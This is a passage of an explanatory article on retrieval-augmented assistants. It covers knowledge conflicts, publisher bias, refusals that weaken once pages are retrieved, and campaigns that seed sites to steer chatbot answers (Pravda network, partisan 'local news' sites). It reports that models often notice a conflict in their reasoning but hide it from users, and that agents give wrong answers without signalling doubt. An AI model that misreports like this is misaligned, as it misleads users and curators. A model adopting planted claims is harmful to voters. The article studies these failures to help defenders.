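| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% | 12.9% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% | 29.8% | 68.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% | 47.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 74.1% | 94.0% | 53.5% | 84.5% |

Every model gave the false answer less often on questions it could answer correctly on its own. GPT-5.1 still gave it for a third of the questions it had just answered correctly, and for 92.0% of questions about events after its training data ended. A curator therefore has the most influence over recent and obscure subjects, where the model's answers will usually reflect a new rule, including any mistake in it.

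Resistance also depends on how well known a fact is. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) used 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. When a single contradicting sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

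In that second condition, models held on to their answers more often for popular subjects. Jeripity Venkata described the pattern with this equation:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β × log(v + 1)

Here p is the probability that the model follows the document, v is the subject's monthly page views on Wikipedia, and a is a constant. For Claude, β was −0.391, so a tenfold increase in views multiplies the odds of following the document by about 10^(−0.391) ≈ 0.41. If Claude followed the document 90% of the time for one subject (odds of 9 to 1), it would do so about 79% of the time for a subject with ten times as many views (odds of 3.7 to 1).

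The two studies give very different rates for similar models, and the instructions probably explain much of the gap. Lai and Huang's basic prompt told models to stick with what they believed, while Jeripity Venkata's prompt placed the sentence before the question without comment. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, the share of answers that followed the document dropped from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. An operator can change how much its collection influences answers by rewriting one line of the prompt.

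### Asking the model to check

A prompt that asks the model to check each passage before using it can still make its answers less accurate. Lai and Huang tested one that also told the model to base its answer mainly on the passage. On the older events, GPT-5.1's rate of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8%. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer.

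In one case, o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra as Joe Biden's choice for health secretary in December 2020, even when given a false passage naming Julian Castro. Under the checking prompt, it switched to Castro. The model had to check whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent, and a false passage can meet all three criteria.

Most of the increase in false answers seems to have come from instructing the models to give the passage priority. On 902 recent questions, a prompt that did this without asking for a check raised the rate of false answers in all five models tested. The rate was lower in all five when the prompt also asked for a check. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison does not completely separate the effects of the two instructions.

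The stronger warning in the table worked better. It told models that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that their own knowledge took precedence. On the older events, it changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point. On the recent questions, where Lai and Huang tested only o4-mini, it cut false answers from 82.3% to 75.2% but also lowered accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points.

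This warning could backfire for an operator whose rules change. Suppose a model had learned the housing association's 2019 dog ban from a public web page during training. If it were told to trust its own knowledge, it might reject the 2026 rule that replaced the ban. Lai and Huang's test probably includes few such cases, because its questions concern particular events and their answers seldom change. An institution that maintains its collection carefully has good reason to give its documents priority, while the warning is more useful for an assistant that searches the open web.

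### Conflicts that users never hear about

Newer models also adopt false claims from documents. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. They selected questions about health, economics and psychology that every model had answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and wrote documents that contradicted the correct answers. In a multiple-choice test, the models chose the document's false answer in most cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so least often.

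Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) noted it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the text shown to the user. In a second test with realistic writing tasks, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, so users are least likely to be warned about the errors that are hardest to spot. Curators also lose out when a model notices an error in a document but doesn't report it. An operator with access to the reasoning could search it for mentions of errors and send those documents for review.

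Agents have a similar problem. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested several agents, including ones based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some of the more accurate agents recognised a conflict while working, then gave a wrong final answer without expressing any doubt. An added instruction often made agents more open about uncertainty but also tended to lower their accuracy.

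Sun and colleagues also gave agents pairs of passages that contradicted each other. Every agent with reported results scored more than 30 percentage points lower than with passages that agreed and were correct. So for the housing association, deleting the 2019 ban is easier than finding a model that reliably picks the 2026 rule over it.

### Preferences for named publishers

Operators often label documents with their publisher and show the label to the model, which can then draw on whatever it learned about that publisher in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on 12 models, most of them small and open-weight, along with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano.

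The researchers gave each model two news stories with the same content under different outlet names and asked which met higher journalistic standards, controlling for the order of the stories. If only the content mattered, each outlet would win about half its comparisons, but several models consistently favoured some outlets over others. The larger models had stronger preferences, and their rankings of outlets largely agreed.

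A second experiment used real coverage of 3,855 news events. For each event, a model chose among articles from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlet names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the name of one of those outlets. This preference may partly explain why Yang found few right-leaning outlets among AI citations.

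Telling models not to favour any outlet had little effect, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. Telling a model what to prioritise worked better in another of the study's tasks, choosing a seller on Amazon. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price, it picked the cheapest offer 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. A news assistant might respond better to "choose the report with the most direct evidence" than to an instruction to ignore names, but the study did not test this.

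An operator could instead hide the publisher's name, but this removes information that can be useful along with the name's effect. In another test, models chose the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for papers on health but 19% for papers on computer vision. Most readers would probably make a similar distinction. The ranking is still a difficulty for curators because it comes from the model's developer and may not match their institution's judgement of its sources.

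Even the form of a source's name can affect how often a model chooses it. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the label gave its name, 53% when it gave its X handle, @apfactcheck, and 51% when it gave the address of its X page. A curator who stores handles instead of names could therefore accidentally make a model less likely to choose a trusted source. Khan and colleagues also warn that an impostor could choose a name similar to that of a trusted outlet.

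Labels about authorship can have a similar effect. For the doctoral thesis *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) gave Mistral, Llama 3 and GPT-4 documents labelled as written by a person or by AI. All three were more likely to cite documents with the human label, regardless of who had written them. In one setting, the relevant documents were AI-written and the irrelevant ones human-written. Swapping the true labels for false ones raised the share of Llama 3's citations that were correct from 45.4% to 57.2%. The share of correct answers rose only from 73.0% to 74.8%, so the labels affected which documents the model cited much more than whether its answers were correct.

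### Institutions, individuals and repetition

A model's preference for a real newspaper may reflect its politics, its fame or the quality of its reporting. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. They showed 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a fictional person's date of birth, and had them choose between the two values. They then measured how far naming the sources shifted the choice:

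source preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model picks the value in table A. Suppose P(A) is 50% when neither table names a source, and rises to 60% when table A comes from a government office and table B from a social media user. The model's preference for the government office over the social media user is then 10 percentage points.

Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

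Repetition reversed the models' preference for the government over social media users. When one user's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured it over the government's table, although no new source had confirmed it. When a single table was attributed to two users, the models still favoured the government's. Repeating the text therefore mattered more than the number of sources that agreed.

An instruction to weigh credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way with and without the repeated table. Fine-tuning combined with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference.

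A curator who cannot retrain the model can still remove duplicates from the collection, but near-copies are harder to find. A single document can also cause repetition, because neighbouring passages overlap and the model may receive the same sentence twice. Software that removes duplicates also needs to record where each copy came from, because two independent reports of the same fact are better evidence than one report printed twice.

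These models had to pick an answer from short tables without reasoning first, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary use. When Schuster and colleagues let the models decline to answer, most rarely did, and 11 of the 13 produced the same ranking of sources as before.

### Fewer refusals with Wikipedia or the web

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, found that models trained to refuse harmful requests often stopped refusing them when given access to a reputable collection. They tested five small models without retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the web. The table gives refusal rates for one of their two sets of harmful requests. The last column shows the rates when the models were also instructed to consider safety before searching and to review the answer afterwards.

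| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Web | Web with safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 65% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 63% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 57% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 68% | 57% | 73% |

The margins of error reach about 12 percentage points, so small differences mean little. But refusals fell for every model, and the safety instructions restored most of the lost refusals in some models and had no effect on others. Safety scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, also fell. GPT-4o-mini's went from 4.59 without retrieval to 4.10 with Wikipedia and 4.06 with the web. Answers to questions about social groups became more stereotyped.

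In a test with Llama 3.2, retrieving a single document caused most of the drop in refusals. Retrieving more documents had little further effect, and better search did not restore them. On 250 harmless requests, web access did not significantly change the safety score.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the documents, because the systems with retrieval also had instructions to search and answer. Yu and colleagues suggest that such instructions may shift the model's task from judging a request to completing it. To measure the documents' effect, researchers have to vary only the documents.

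### When pages warn against the conduct

In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) did this with 320 harmful requests from an existing test set and 1,405 real web pages. They graded each page for its relevance to the request and for whether it opposed or enabled the conduct. Eight open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, each fetched a given page and then answered. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and its scores agreed well with human reviewers' scores on a sample.

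| What the model retrieved | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| Pages on unrelated subjects | 1.72 |
| Relevant pages that oppose the conduct | 2.25 |
| Relevant pages that directly enable it | 2.91 |

Pages that opposed the conduct, for example by warning of its dangers, raised the average score from 1.80 without retrieval to 2.25, an increase of 25%. This does not mean that a quarter of the answers became harmful. The score rose for seven of the eight models, and the rise was statistically reliable for five.

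Nawal and colleagues argue that a page triggers harmful answers by being relevant to a dangerous subject. Even a page that argues against the subject may activate related knowledge in the model's weights, and the harmful content then comes from the model. The unrelated pages did not raise the score, which supports this account. The researchers also found that harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page. In one case, the model went from refusing completely to complying fully when given a page about emergency procedures.

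The best evidence comes from a test that masked the words specific to the dangerous subject and left the page's disapproving tone intact. The models went back to refusing. The main comparison is less well controlled, because pages that oppose the conduct also differ from other pages in length, authority and vocabulary.

A collection made up entirely of responsible pages can still weaken an assistant's refusals. A health service needs pages about poisons, and a bank needs pages about fraud. Removing these pages would make the assistant less useful to people trying to stay safe, and an exclusion list of untrustworthy sites would leave them in place.

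### Do the strongest models behave the same way?

The evidence on knowledge conflicts applies best to current models, because it includes GPT-5.5 and other models from 2026. The evidence on source preferences comes from older and mostly smaller models. The larger models in Khan and colleagues' tests had stronger preferences, so newer models probably have them too, but they may rank sources differently.

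The loss of refusals is more doubtful, because Nawal and colleagues repeated the test of opposing pages on six other models and found much smaller effects on most of them.

| Model | Change in harm score with opposing pages |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | +0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet | +0.07 |
| GPT-4 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.61 |

Claude refused essentially everything without retrieval, with an average score of 1.00, and still refused nearly everything with the opposing pages. The Gemini models changed about as much as the small open ones, so coming from a large commercial developer did not guarantee protection. All six models are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may refuse more reliably but also know more about dangerous subjects, so their failures could do more harm. The 25% figure is therefore a poor estimate for those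 stronger models, and an operator has to test its own model with its own documents.

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the page, but an agent might refuse a request before it searches. When Nawal and colleagues let 11 models choose whether to search, 10 searched in response to at least 5% of the harmful requests, and six in response to more than a quarter. Refusing before the search would therefore prevent only some of the harm.

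### Which safeguards helped

Filtering the collection did little. Llama Guard, a Meta safety classifier, flagged only 18.8% of the pages that opposed the conduct and 39.4% of those that directly enabled it. Changing the form of the pages did not solve the problem either. The average harm score was still 0.58 higher than without retrieval when the models received summaries, and 0.88 higher when they received short passages selected for relevance.

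Having the model fetch the page in an earlier turn, before it saw the harmful request, helped somewhat, lowering the average score from 2.66 to 2.44. Nawal and colleagues think that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has acted on it by fetching a page. The change did not reduce performance on ordinary trivia questions, but it made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful. An agent that chooses its own searches also can't use this method, because it has to see the request before it searches.

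Classifiers that checked more than the page did better. When Llama Guard classified the request and page together, it stopped 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. It relied mainly on the request, since it stopped only 35.0% of the same pages when they were paired with a neutral request.

Checking the finished answer had the largest effect. In the main test, 47.1% of answers with retrieval scored 3 or higher, and filtering the answers with Llama Guard reduced that to 5.1%. But the filter also had a false alarm rate of 21% to 25%, which would make many assistants frustrating to use. GOV.UK Chat checks both the question and the answer. The results of Nawal and colleagues support checking both, provided the operator also measures how many legitimate answers its filters block.

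## Publishers who write for retrieval, and lists that shut them out

A safety classifier that looks for dangerous content will let through a polite article praising a candidate for Congress. The article can still affect what an assistant tells voters, and its publisher needs no access to the index. Outsiders gain this influence by writing about subjects that few others cover, by imitating trusted outlets, and by repeating a claim across many sites. Some also plant documents to manipulate a system's answers, a practice researchers call poisoning.

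The Ballot Brief is a website about the 2026 US midterm elections. According to *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), one man runs the site, builds it with AI and designed it to influence chatbots' answers. In tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but it often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. A new site can apparently get into chatbots' answers even when reliable guides already exist.

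A void can open suddenly when a false accusation appears, because a search in the first hours may find the accusation but no rebuttal. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

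Some publishers borrow another outlet's reputation by imitating it. Chatbots have sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to look like them, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a case in which Meta AI credited the French magazine Le Point with a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, which had published no such report.

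Repetition can hide where a claim came from. Pravda, a network of pro-Russian news sites, published 3.6 million articles in 2024. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors regularly used its sites as sources, so a Pravda claim could reach readers under Wikipedia's name. Repetition can also sway the model directly, as it did in the experiment with invented sources.

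### Partisan sites that resemble local news

Political groups in the United States run many websites that look like local newspapers. Critics call these sites "pink slime", and most lack local reporting, according to the Tow Center's *“Pink Slime”: Partisan journalism and the future of local news*. Both progressive and conservative funders support such sites, but one network, Metric Media, runs the vast majority of them, more than 1,100. Metric Media has ties to conservative and pro-business groups.

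In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit in Politico of how chatbots use partisan news sites. They gave seven chatbots election prompts about 12 of these sites, half of them left-leaning and half right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

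| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's score by about four points and the ranking is only approximate. NewsGuard also built the prompts around the 12 sites, so the overall rate shows what can happen when such a site covers the subject. It is probably higher than the rate for election questions in general.

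Only one of the 168 answers told the user that a cited site was partisan. Thirteen answers (7.7%) named only a partisan site as a source in their text. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so recent output may matter more to a chatbot's search than the number of sites a network owns.

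NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this problem because it sells source ratings, including a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays them inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Politico did not replicate the audit, but reporters at NPR, the US public radio network, found much the same thing with a different set of sites.

Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, describes asking ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, saying he had the most detailed published plan, and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a source of reporting on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive race, and the ten belong to a larger group of 37. According to Bot Mutiny's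 *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test.

Huo could not find out who runs the sites. McCann may well have had the most detailed plan, in which case a fact-check of the answer would find nothing wrong. The user's problem is that an advertisement looked like a newspaper's judgement. An operator can address this, since Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the same sites.

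### The dispute over the Pravda network

In March 2025, NewsGuard audited ten leading chatbots for Russian propaganda. They repeated false claims spread by the Pravda network 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer 18.22% of the time (Maxwell, 2025, *Russia Is ‘Grooming’ Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*). Seven of the chatbots cited articles from the network. Six repeated as fact the false claim that Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. Trump's company had never offered it in Ukraine.

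The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had concluded a month earlier that the network probably aimed mainly to manipulate AI rather than reach human readers. It called this "LLM grooming", according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). The term covers two routes by which articles can reach a chatbot. They can enter the model's training data, where a retrieval exclusion list can't remove them, or the system can find them when it searches. The chatbots' citations of Pravda articles are evidence of the second route. A claim repeated without a citation could have come by either route, or from a different publisher.

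Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed the claim that Russia had groomed the models, having found little evidence for it in a small-scale analysis. Chatbots occasionally referred to Kremlin-linked sites, but the researchers thought data voids could explain this. If so, users would see such references only when they asked a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards failed, so most people would rarely encounter them.

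The choice of questions may explain part of the disagreement. NewsGuard's audits combine innocent prompts with leading ones and ones that imitate a malign actor, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*. The leading and malign prompts help find weaknesses but raise the failure rate above what an ordinary user would encounter. The two sides also agree on more than the headlines suggest. NewsGuard's co-chief executive, Crovitz, had himself blamed data voids in a 2024 commentary, *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*.

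Newer results are more reassuring about chatbots. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six of them with 30 questions about 15 recent false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were neutral, and half were worded as if the false event were real. On average, the chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. Ordinary search results left the narratives unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and the AI summaries above search results did so more often still. But one of the four search engines tested was Russia's Yandex, which may have made ordinary search look worse.

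The prompts differed from those of 2025, so the rise from 48% to about 75% is an imperfect measure of progress. Google also objected that such queries are rare. Sources still seemed to matter for Claude at least, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), the largest study, casts doubt on both the grooming and the data void explanations. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that hostile states own or influence in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations. Most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions, so grooming by a covert network explains little of the total.

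Data voids don't explain much of it either, because the state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. They also didn't become more common as the election approached. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources in Russian, and found a similar rate (20.9%) in Russian-language answers about Sweden's election. The answers were generally factual but rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated.

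A smaller audit, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, found the same difference between languages in September 2026. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results saved with 14 of 98 Russian answers, but with none of the 98 matching English answers. An operator that tests its assistant only in English could miss the problem.

### Testing an exclusion list on data voids

Data voids matter more when a study looks for them deliberately. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, a French model, with questions written about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. It examined 128 answers from each model that concerned contested or false claims.

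| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of those, stated it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of those, neither (the remainder) | 12% | 32% |

The models look equally bad in the first row because it also counts answers that repeat a claim in order to question it. Across all 128 answers, Claude stated the claim as true in about 20% (0.70 × 0.28) and Mistral in about 34% (0.71 × 0.48). The questions were chosen because reliable coverage was missing, so these rates don't show how often either model misleads people in ordinary use.

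In one question, the researchers asked whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Russian state-aligned sites reported that it had, but the researchers say it had not. Mistral answered yes without caveat, citing the Russian defence ministry. Claude also reported the ministry's claim, but added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from rejecting the claim for lack of evidence to stating it as fact. Anyone auditing such a system therefore has to ask each question repeatedly.

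The researchers then tested a remedy, an exclusion list of 191 sites, on Claude alone. Across 34 matched answers, the listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and for one with it.

The list had no clear effect on whether the answers agreed with the claim. The Global Disinformation Index gives the counts as 10 and 13 out of 34 but doesn't label them. If they follow the same order as the counts for search results, 10 answers agreed without the list and 13 with it. The order makes little difference to the conclusion, because the gap is 9 percentage points and, with so few answers, a rough 95% margin of error is 22 points either way. If the counts are in that order, the list could have made the answers somewhat better, considerably worse or no different.

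The list had limited room to improve the answers, because Claude often did not agree with the claim even when its search returned excluded sites. Without the list, this happened in at least 17 of the 30 searches that returned such sites, even if all the answers that agreed came from those searches.

Removing a site also doesn't remove the claim, because sites not on the list may carry it too. Even if no page supporting the claim were left, it would still be in the user's question. Mistral's results also suggest that removing sites isn't enough. The researchers never saw it retrieve pages from TASS, RT or Sputnik, the main Russian state outlets, yet it repeated contested claims as often as Claude, which did retrieve them.

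The Global Disinformation Index has a stake in the outcome, because its website describes a regularly updated exclusion list as its core product and companies pay to license it. The organisation published a result that offers little support for that product, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the finding. A more informative test would use several hundred answers per condition and compare the list with other remedies, such as telling the model to disclose when all its sources trace to one interested party.

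### Lists, labels and viewpoint filters

An operator can exclude known bad sites, permit only approved ones, label sources by credibility, or filter passages by viewpoint. The methods differ most in how they treat new sites and data voids.

| Method | A new partisan site | A data void |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion list | Gets in until someone lists it | Unlisted copies of the claim remain |
| Allow list | Stays out until someone approves it | The search may return nothing |
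| Credibility labels | Has no label until someone rates it | The user gets a warning if the sources have ratings |
| Viewpoint filter | May lose its most one-sided passages | The filter has few other views to compare |

Exclusion lists are always somewhat out of date. The Alaska Independent, one of the partisan sites that Novaknown describes, registered its web address on 30 May 2026. On 7 August, the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local outlet, reported on the organisation behind the site. A list that relied on such reporting would have missed the site for ten weeks of an election campaign. Lists can also be too long for the tools that apply them. OpenAI's web search tool accepts at most 100 blocked domains, and the list in the experiment had 191.

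An allow list avoids this delay but excludes many good sources along with the bad ones. A list of large national outlets would have left out the Juneau Independent, which exposed the partisan site. It could also exclude foreign reporting. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR about conspiracy theories that only a Turkish source had debunked. A chatbot found that source and summarised it in English. Allow lists work better for narrow subjects such as drug safety, where a few institutions publish most of what users need, than for local politics.

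Labels keep a source available and give the model or the user information about it. For a partisan site, the most useful label may be the owner's name. A label such as "a site funded by a group that supports this candidate" lets a voter judge the article. It has to appear in the answer, because few people will buy a browser extension to see it. If the label goes only to the model, the operator has to test how it affects the output, since models already favour some publishers and instructions don't reliably change that.

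NewsGuard tested two of its own datasets as a safeguard by applying them to commercial models and asking the models about false claims from Russian influence operations. According to NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection*, this "completely eliminated" false claims from the responses, while the ten leading chatbots repeated disinformation in one answer in five. NewsGuard was testing a product it sells, and if the claims were already in its database, the test also provides little evidence of how the safeguard handles falsehoods that nobody has catalogued yet.

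#### How a viewpoint filter works

Automatic viewpoint filters don't need to know who published a passage. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, describe one that starts with a set of passages expressing different views on the same question. The software computes their vectors and finds the direction in which they differ most, called the polarization axis. It then gives each retrieved passage a score:

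PS(d) = u · E(d)

E(d) is the passage's vector and u is a vector of length 1 along the axis. The passage's bias is the distance between its score and the score of a reference passage, such as one people have judged neutral. Suppose u is (0.6, 0.8), a campaign article's vector is (0, 1) and the neutral reference's vector is (0.8, −0.6). The article scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and the reference scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the article's bias is 0.8. The filter combines such scores with relevance to choose passages.

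In a test on passages about 50 social, cultural and technological questions, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.896 (1 would be a perfect match) with GPT-5.2's ranking of how strongly each passage supported or opposed the proposition. But a language model's ranking is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. When truthful but one-sided passages skewed a collection, the filter cut the resulting shift in answers by a factor of more than 6.2. Wu and Saxena found that older methods for diversifying search results either let through many of the one-sided passages or discarded many useful ones.

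The filter can only compare passages with each other, so it is weakest where every available page makes the same claim. It also doesn't account for the weight of evidence, and neither does an even split of articles. If the question is whether vaccines cause autism, an article with a firm "no" as its answer may lie at one end of the axis, and a filter that favours the middle could remove it.

### Censorship, criteria and appeals

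Critics accuse the companies that compile these lists of censoring publishers. The concern is reasonable, because an operator can remove a publisher from every answer its assistant gives without telling the publisher or the users. If several AI companies license the same list, one mistaken entry could shut a small newspaper out of much of the market. The raters' independence is also in dispute. The *Global Disinformation Index* encyclopedia entry records allegations that the organisation is politically biased and says it has received money from governments and from companies that license its list.

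An assistant that used no list would still not be neutral, because its search system already favours some publishers. Without a safeguard, it favours those who publish most or write best for chatbots. Axios argues that no chatbot can give political answers that satisfy everyone, because Americans on the left and right increasingly disagree about basic facts. Even so, an operator can publish its criteria for choosing sources.

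The easiest criteria to defend concern a publisher's conduct rather than its opinions. An operator might exclude sites that impersonate another outlet or invent events, and label those that hide their owners. Under such a rule, the Kalamazoo Beacon would get a label because it poses as a newspaper without disclosing who runs it, while an openly Democratic site with the same articles would not. Even a fair rule can affect the parties unequally. In NewsGuard's audit, answers cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones, so labelling every site in the test would have affected many more left-leaning citations. An unequal result therefore doesn't prove bias, though it is a reason to examine individual decisions.

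NewsGuard's *The Who and How of Ten Years of Russian Disinformation* links to the company's published process and criteria for rating websites. These criteria help outsiders, but a publisher also needs to know that it is on a list and which criterion it failed. It should be able to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, and the deadline for deciding the appeal should be short enough to matter during an election.

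An operator could name the sites it excludes and give its reasons, while keeping private how it detects copies of those sites. Naming them might prompt propagandists to move to new addresses, but propagandists can already discover an exclusion by asking the chatbot a few questions. Secrecy therefore mainly disadvantages honest publishers who don't know they should check.

European Union sanctions against RT and Sputnik are more transparent than most commercial lists because they name the outlets in a public legal act. But publishing a list doesn't ensure that AI companies apply it. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian state media, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

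Users have an interest in these decisions too. When a search finds reports only on excluded sites, the assistant could say that it found no reliable source and left some results out. The person who asked about Volnoye would then know that the claim exists and that no independent source has confirmed it. They could still look up the excluded reports.

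## How fast an error can be corrected or deleted

An exclusion list removes a whole site from an assistant's answers, but more often a single page is wrong and its publisher corrects it. The software then has to detect the change, fetch the page, cut it into passages, compute new vectors and update the index before the assistant's answer can change. If the operator stores finished answers for reuse, those based on the old page must also expire.

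### The path of a correction

GOV.UK Chat detects changes quickly because the publishing system notifies it of each one, and correcting a fee may mean replacing a single passage. Updating the index need not cause much delay either. In a test with 500 vectors reported in *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026), even a full rebuild took only 2.25 seconds. A lost notification is a bigger risk, because the old text then stays in the index until someone notices.

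On the open web, a search company usually has to revisit a page to learn that it has changed. Google tells site owners that this can take from a few days to a few weeks, and that repeated requests don't speed it up. OpenAI says its search needs about 24 hours to adjust when a site withdraws a page by changing its robots.txt file.

Stored answers add further delay. America.gov, for example, could keep giving an old figure for up to two hours after the government corrected it.

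These delays add up. Suppose the housing association's software checks for changed documents once a night, updates the index once an hour and stores answers for two hours. If someone corrects a rule just after the nightly check, tenants could receive the old answer for another 27 hours (24 + 1 + 2). Having the publishing software send a notification of each change, as GOV.UK's does, would shorten that delay by up to 24 hours, while storing answers for one hour instead of two would shorten it by only one.

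### Where a deleted fact survives

Even after the index has the new text, the old claim may remain in other documents or in the model's weights. The association's 2019 dog ban might also appear in a tenants' handbook, and the model might have learned it from a public web page. A curator who still gets the old answer needs to know where it came from, because deleting more documents can't change the weights.

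Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, devised a way to separate the two causes. They studied a model that its developers had trained to look up facts in an external database rather than store them in its weights. Each database entry links a subject to an object, for example "Geri Halliwell, famous for, Spice Girls". The researchers deleted a fact along with every equivalent entry under another name, then compared the model's answers in three conditions:

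- The database is complete and retrieval is on.
- The fact is gone and retrieval is on.
- The fact is gone and retrieval is off.

If the model still answers correctly with retrieval off, the answer must come from its weights. If it answers correctly only with retrieval on, it must be using other entries.

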